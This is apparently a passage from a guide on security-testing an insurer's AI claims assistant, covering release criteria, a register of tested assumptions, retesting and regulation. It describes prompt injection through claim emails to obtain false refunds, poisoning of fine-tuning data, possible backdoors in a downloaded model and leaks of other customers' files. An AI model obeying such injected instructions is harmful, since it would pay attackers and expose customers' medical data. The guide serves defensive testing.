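The insurer should write its release criteria before anyone runs a test. It is easier to decide honestly whether the assistant can go live if the insurer has already agreed what each result would mean.

### Setting release criteria in advance

A release gate is a point in development that a system may pass only if it meets stated criteria. For each assumption, the criteria should specify the test, the result needed to pass, and what the insurer will do if the assistant fails.

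It makes sense to base the criteria on the harm the company could bear. If the claims director decides that the insurer could absorb a £30,000 loss from a single attack, and the limit is £10,000 a day, staff would have to stop the attack within three days. Requiring an alert within 24 hours leaves some margin for a weekend. Nobody can put a similar figure on the harm from exposing a customer's medical details, so the criterion for A4, the assumption that the model sees only the sender's claim file, is that no text from another customer's file reaches the stand-in model.

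For A3, the assumption about the input filter, the insurer might let the assistant issue refunds on its own only if it passes two attack tests and the filter blocks no more than 10 of the 500 genuine claims. In the first test, none of the 300 unseen emails may succeed. In the second, two testers who know how the filter works must fail to get a false refund within a week. If the assistant fails either test, every refund will need staff approval.

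People who write criteria after seeing the results tend to fit them to what the system achieved. Suppose the insurer has set no criterion, and the testers get a false refund on their 45th try, after the insurer has paid for fine-tuning and announced a launch date. A manager may argue that a real claimant wouldn't know how the filter works, that the successful email was oddly worded, and that the refund was only £80. All of this may be true, but nobody has an equal incentive to look for failed attacks that nearly worked, so the adjustments all favour release.

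Repeating a test until it passes has a similar effect. If the true success rate of malicious emails is 1%, the assistant has about a 5% chance of stopping all 300. Suppose the developers respond to each failure with a change that makes no difference, then test again with 300 new emails. The chance of at least one pass is 22% after five tests and 40% after ten. The insurer should record every run and judge the assistant on all of them, unless the developers can explain why a change should have fixed the problem.

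If a criterion turns out to be badly chosen, the insurer can change it, but somebody outside the project should approve the change in writing, and the register should keep the old criterion and the result judged against it.

### What to do when an assumption fails

The insurer can redesign the system, add a control, narrow the system's use, accept the risk or stop the project. Redesign is usually best if it removes the need for the assumption. When the stand-in fetched other customers' files by claim number, the team removed the lookup tool and had other software choose the file, so the insurer no longer has to rely on the model to select the right one.

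Adding a control often takes less work. A5 failed because the payment system limited each refund but not the day's total, and adding a daily limit fixed that. A new control also needs a test because it relies on its own assumption, in this case that the limit counts simultaneous requests correctly.

Narrowing what a system is used for makes sense when nobody knows how to remove a weakness, such as prompt injection. The assistant could draft replies and propose refunds while staff approve each payment. In the earlier example, an attacker who reused a working email collected about £6,200 from 100 emails. If staff wrongly approve 40% of the bad refunds, the same attack would collect about £2,500.

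Someone has to accept whatever risk remains. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) requires each assessed system to have named risk owners with the authority to commit resources and to accept or reduce risks. At the insurer, the risk owner should be the claims director, whose budget would bear the loss, not the developer who wants to finish the project. The written acceptance should state the largest expected loss and an expiry date, such as "up to £30,000 per attack, until 31 March".

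The claims director can accept a loss of the insurer's own money, but customers would bear much of the harm if their medical details leaked. If the team can't correct A4, the insurer should stop the project or build an assistant that never receives claim files. Stopping is easier when the insurer has spent £20,000 rather than £200,000, which is another reason to test A4 before integration.

### When a test is inconclusive

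A test is inconclusive if its result would have been likely whether the assumption was true or false. This can happen because the test didn't work, as when the connection script for A6 fails even on an office computer, or because it was too small or covered only part of the assumption. If the stand-in received files for just 40 of the 1,000 invented customers, a search that found no misplaced code words provides little evidence about the other 960.

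The insurer should record such a result as "inconclusive" and treat the assumption as untested. People under pressure to release a system easily read "we found no problem" as "there is no problem".

The next step depends on whether a better test exists. The insurer should repair the connection script and run it again, since the repair might take only an hour. A search for a backdoor in the downloaded model could continue indefinitely, so the insurer should set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and then rely on the limits outside the model.

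### The completed register

The table below completes the insurer's register, using the example results from earlier sections and supposing that the tests run after each correction passed. Evidence is strong if the test would very probably have given a different result had the conclusion been wrong. A single counterexample is strong evidence that an assumption is false, but even a long series of failed attacks may be only moderate evidence that it is true.

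| Entry | Result | Strength of evidence | Decision | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: No outsider can place text in the fine-tuning data | False. Customers wrote many of the emails | Strong | Redesign: train on 20,000 randomly chosen emails, with at most five from each policyholder, and have staff read them all | New emails, new labellers or any retraining |
| A2: The model is the publisher's and has no backdoor | True for the publisher's signature. Inconclusive for a backdoor | Strong for the signature, weak for the absence of a backdoor | Accept the remaining risk (owner: claims director) and rely on limits outside the model | New base model, new version or quantized copy; a better detection method |
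| A3: The input filter stops hidden instructions | False. None of 300 prepared emails succeeded, but a tester succeeded on the 45th try | Strong that it is false, moderate on how often | Narrow the use: staff approve every refund | Retraining; a new filter, system prompt, tool or type of input; a newly published attack |
| A4: The model sees only the sender's claim file | False at first. True after the redesign | Strong for the failure, moderate for the corrected design | Redesign: other software identifies the customer and selects the file | A change to the database search, customer login or permissions |
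| A5: A manipulated model can cost at most £10,000 a day | False at first, at £800,000. True with the new limit | Strong | Add a control: a limit on total refunds in any 24 hours | A change to the payment system or its limits; any new way to pay customers |
| A6: The test environment cannot reach live payments or the internet | True. The script connected only from the office computer | Strong, but only for that session | Continue testing | Every test session; a change of network rules, passwords or cloud provider |

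Four of the six assumptions were false when the insurer first tested them. It can still release a more limited assistant than it planned, because the remaining weaknesses now lead to losses that somebody has agreed to bear. The weaker assumption that replaced A1 needs its own row, as do the new assumptions that the redesign and controls introduced.

### When to test again

The NIST profile calls for retesting when developers retrain a model or add a data source. The insurer should also retest when it adopts a new base model, adds a tool or changes permissions, and when a new kind of attack appears.

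Each trigger affects only some of the entries. A new base model reopens A2 and A3, and the insurer would have to repeat its fine-tuning and the tests that follow. It wouldn't need to repeat the stand-in tests for A4 and A5 unless the surrounding software had also changed.

A new tool or permission, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged but can create new risks. If the insurer lets the assistant change customers' addresses, a hidden instruction can now redirect a replacement bank card. The team has to return to the diagram and write new assumptions before it knows what to test. A new system prompt is easier to overlook because anyone can edit it in a minute. ETSI's baseline security standard, EN 304 223, recommends keeping a log of changes to prompts and other settings. The insurer could use this log to reopen A3 automatically whenever the prompt changes.

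When a new attack appears, nothing in the insurer's system changes, so its staff won't learn from internal logs that they need to run a test. Somebody has to read about new attacks, perhaps for a few hours each month, and try the relevant ones.

When a company uses a model over the internet, the supplier may replace the model without asking. ETSI recommends that developers help operators evaluate such changes, for example by giving them early access or offering numbered versions. The insurer avoids this problem because it keeps its own copy of the open-weight model.

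### Which tests can run automatically

Developers can automate any test that has a clear result and doesn't need a person's judgement. On every build, meaning each time they assemble a new version of the software, the insurer's tools could:

- try the forbidden network connections;
- compare the model file's hash with the recorded one;
- have the stand-in request too many refunds and other customers' files;
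- send the assistant each attack that has worked before, at least five times;
- run a set of genuine claims to check that the filter still lets them through.

The stand-in tests should take only minutes because they don't run a language model. If the saved attacks take too long, the insurer can run a sample on each build and the full set overnight.

People still have to invent attacks, read training emails, judge whether a refund was reasonable and rehearse a shutdown. The insurer should schedule this work before a release and after a relevant trigger, and perhaps once a year even if nothing seems to have changed. It should also test the staff who approve refunds, since new employees may miss more bad requests than the people in the original test.

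After a system changes, an automatic test can keep passing even though it no longer covers everything in the assumption. Suppose the insurer lets the assistant send £50 shopping vouchers through a separate system. Every night, the stand-in still requests £800,000 in refunds, the payment system still stops at £10,000, and the test for A5 passes. But the test doesn't cover vouchers, and a manipulated model could send one in reply to each of 4,000 daily emails, at a cost of £200,000 a day.

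An old pass from human testers can mislead in the same way. A pass recorded in March may be for a model with a different prompt and one fewer tool. The register should store the version of the model, prompt, filter and permissions with each result. The release gate can then compare these with the versions about to go live and mark the result as expired if they differ. Each result should also have an expiry date, because attackers improve even when the system stays the same.

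### Telling real testing from paperwork

A smaller insurer that wanted to buy the finished assistant would be an acquirer, in NIST's terms, and would have to judge tests it didn't run. It should ask to see particular results. A long security policy won't help much, because a company can write one without testing anything.

The acquirer can start by checking when the tests took place. If they were all in the fortnight before launch, the results can't have influenced the design much. If the stand-in exposed the missing refund limit in March and the developers added the limit in April, the test improved the design. The acquirer should compare the dates in the register with the code's version history, which is harder to fake afterwards than a date in a document.

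The acquirer should also look for failures. Four of the six assumptions in the insurer's register failed at first, which is not surprising for a new design. A supplier that reports no failed tests may have an unusually good product, but it more likely ran easy tests or left out the failures. The acquirer can ask which test changed the design most, since a team that did the work will have an answer.

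A reported result also needs a description of the attacker. A claim such as "resists 99% of prompt injections" could come from testing one old attack copied 300 times, or from a week of attacks by people who knew every detail of the filter. The supplier should be able to state what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made, what counted as success, and which version they attacked.

The acquirer should find out who the testers were and who could overrule them. An employee from another department may be independent enough if they don't report to the project manager. An outside company isn't fully independent if the supplier can choose which of its findings customers see. Even independent testers need relevant skills, since someone who knows nothing about insurance may overlook a refund that any claims handler would question.

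If the supplier won't hand over its register because the contents would help attackers, the acquirer can ask to read it at the supplier's office. The acquirer can also write 20 malicious emails and watch the supplier run them. Twenty attempts are far too few to measure a low success rate, but they would show whether the supplier has a working test system.

An auditor can use the same questions, but should also choose a few passed entries at random and have the supplier repeat those tests, because if the supplier chooses the tests, it will demonstrate its best ones.

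### What two ETSI specifications add

ETSI has two projects that could make such checks more uniform. One is TS 104 216, which ETSI says gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223, the baseline standard. Early in 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. If a supplier claims to have passed an assessment under TS 104 216, the acquirer should ask which version the assessor used and which tests the assessor ran. A certificate would mean little without those details, because the baseline standard leaves the choice of attacks and pass marks open.

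TS 104 008, the specification on continuous auditing quoted above, came out in January 2026 and describes how to keep an assessment current while a system changes. A company first collects the requirements that laws, standards and its own policies set for its system. It then identifies the risks and turns the requirements into measurements, each with a threshold and a frequency. Software takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and produces a report. If a result misses its threshold, the company must revoke or adjust the system's conformity status.

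Several of its rules would improve the insurer's register. A company must justify each pass mark by how and where it will use the system, and identify known sources of uncertainty in its measurements. Interested parties review the method before regular assessments begin. Each deployment of a new model triggers an assessment, and scheduled reviews, system updates and security anomalies can too.

However, ETSI specifies a process for organising tests and leaves the choice of tests to the company. Every assessment must cover cybersecurity, but no particular attack is compulsory. Even when an outside auditor does the assessment, the developer chooses the scope and measurements, although the auditor can review those choices. The assessment also leaves out any risk the developer has accepted. The insurer could accept the risk of prompt injection and then receive a clean report that doesn't cover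 it, so an acquirer should ask for the list of accepted risks.

A worked example in TS 104 008 resembles the insurer's assistant. A fictional company uses AI to summarise support tickets and draft replies, and scans the outputs and logs for personal data every week and after each deployment. Its threshold is 0.5%, because detection tools raise too many false alarms for a threshold of zero to be practical. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the system passes.

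That threshold would be far too loose for claim files. If the insurer's assistant wrote 4,000 replies a day, 20 of them could contain personal data that shouldn't be there and the assistant would still pass. The scan also measures normal use, when there may be nobody trying to extract another customer's details. The example is a good model for a routine automatic check, but the insurer would still need the stand-in and human attackers.

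In the other example, a sales forecasting system fails by scoring 0.27 for changes in incoming data, above its limit of 0.20. The report marks it as temporarily non-conformant and gives the company eight days to retrain it. For the insurer, retraining would trigger the tests of A1 and A3 again, and the correction wouldn't be complete until they had run.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Providers choose these thresholds themselves,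 but few other rules forbid them from doing so after seeing the results.

These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

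The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, but not ordinary claims handling. The Act would matter only if the insurer did business in the EU. The insurer should get legal advice before extending the assistant to decisions about cover or price. Data protection law is more pressing, because the claim files are full of personal data and Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which also forms part of UK law, calls for regular testing of security measures where appropriate.

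European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules to support the AI Act. On 7 May, BSI published *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) as a draft for comment. ETSI expects standards of this kind to specify test methods and numerical thresholds in some cases, which would fill the largest gap in the current guidance.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, providers check for themselves whether their systems comply. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examine how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on outside assessors, and identify regulatory blind spots. An acquirer therefore shouldn't assume that an independent tester has examined a system just because its provider declares that it complies with the Act.

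Under a 2022 policy, US federal agencies had to obtain statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. The White House budget office withdrew that policy on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) tells agencies to set their own assurance policies according to their risks and needs. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware. They may continue to use the old attestation form, and their contracts may require producers to provide a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) on request.

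A company that sells AI to the US government may therefore face different demands from different agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes that the new memorandum does not define "software", so it may not cover everything the old policy did. A supplier would be wise to ask each agency whether its rules include model weights and training data.

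### Whether evidence of testing should be mandatory

The main argument for compulsory evidence is that customers can't see whether a supplier tested its assumptions. A supplier that skips the tests can release earlier and charge less, and its product may look identical to a carefully tested one until somebody attacks it. Claimants are in an even weaker position, because they don't choose their insurer's software and can't ask to read its register.

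In the US memorandum, Vought objects that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs. The memorandum contains no data to support this, but the concern is reasonable. A security team has limited time, and filling in forms leaves less of it for testing the system by attacking it. Large suppliers can also hire people to produce documents, while a small company with a safer product may struggle to produce them.

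Making AI tests compulsory now raises another difficulty. Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI products are largely in place, while the testing tools are still being developed. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they may be inclined to favor certification procedures. If they are right, a regulator could soon require certificates without knowing which tests are good enough to justify one. Requiring a fixed list of attacks would be especially harmful, because developers would train their models to resist those particular attacks.

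The objection applies more strongly to statements that a company followed a process than to evidence of results. A form on which a supplier declares that it "performs security testing" takes time to fill in and reveals little. The insurer's register is already complete because the team needed it to make decisions, so showing it to a regulator or customer would take little extra work.

A duty to disclose results could still backfire if regulators or customers punish every reported failure, because suppliers would then run gentler tests and report fewer failures. The rule would need to set a minimum amount of testing, such as a week of attacks by independent testers who know the defences, and treat a corrected failure as a sign of proper testing. It should also let pass marks depend on how the system will be used.

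Requiring developers to provide evidence seems justified for systems that can seriously harm people who have no say in their use, provided that developers date each test, state which attackers they considered, and report failures as well as passes. For a tool that only sorts a company's own meeting notes, even a short compulsory report would probably not be worth the effort.
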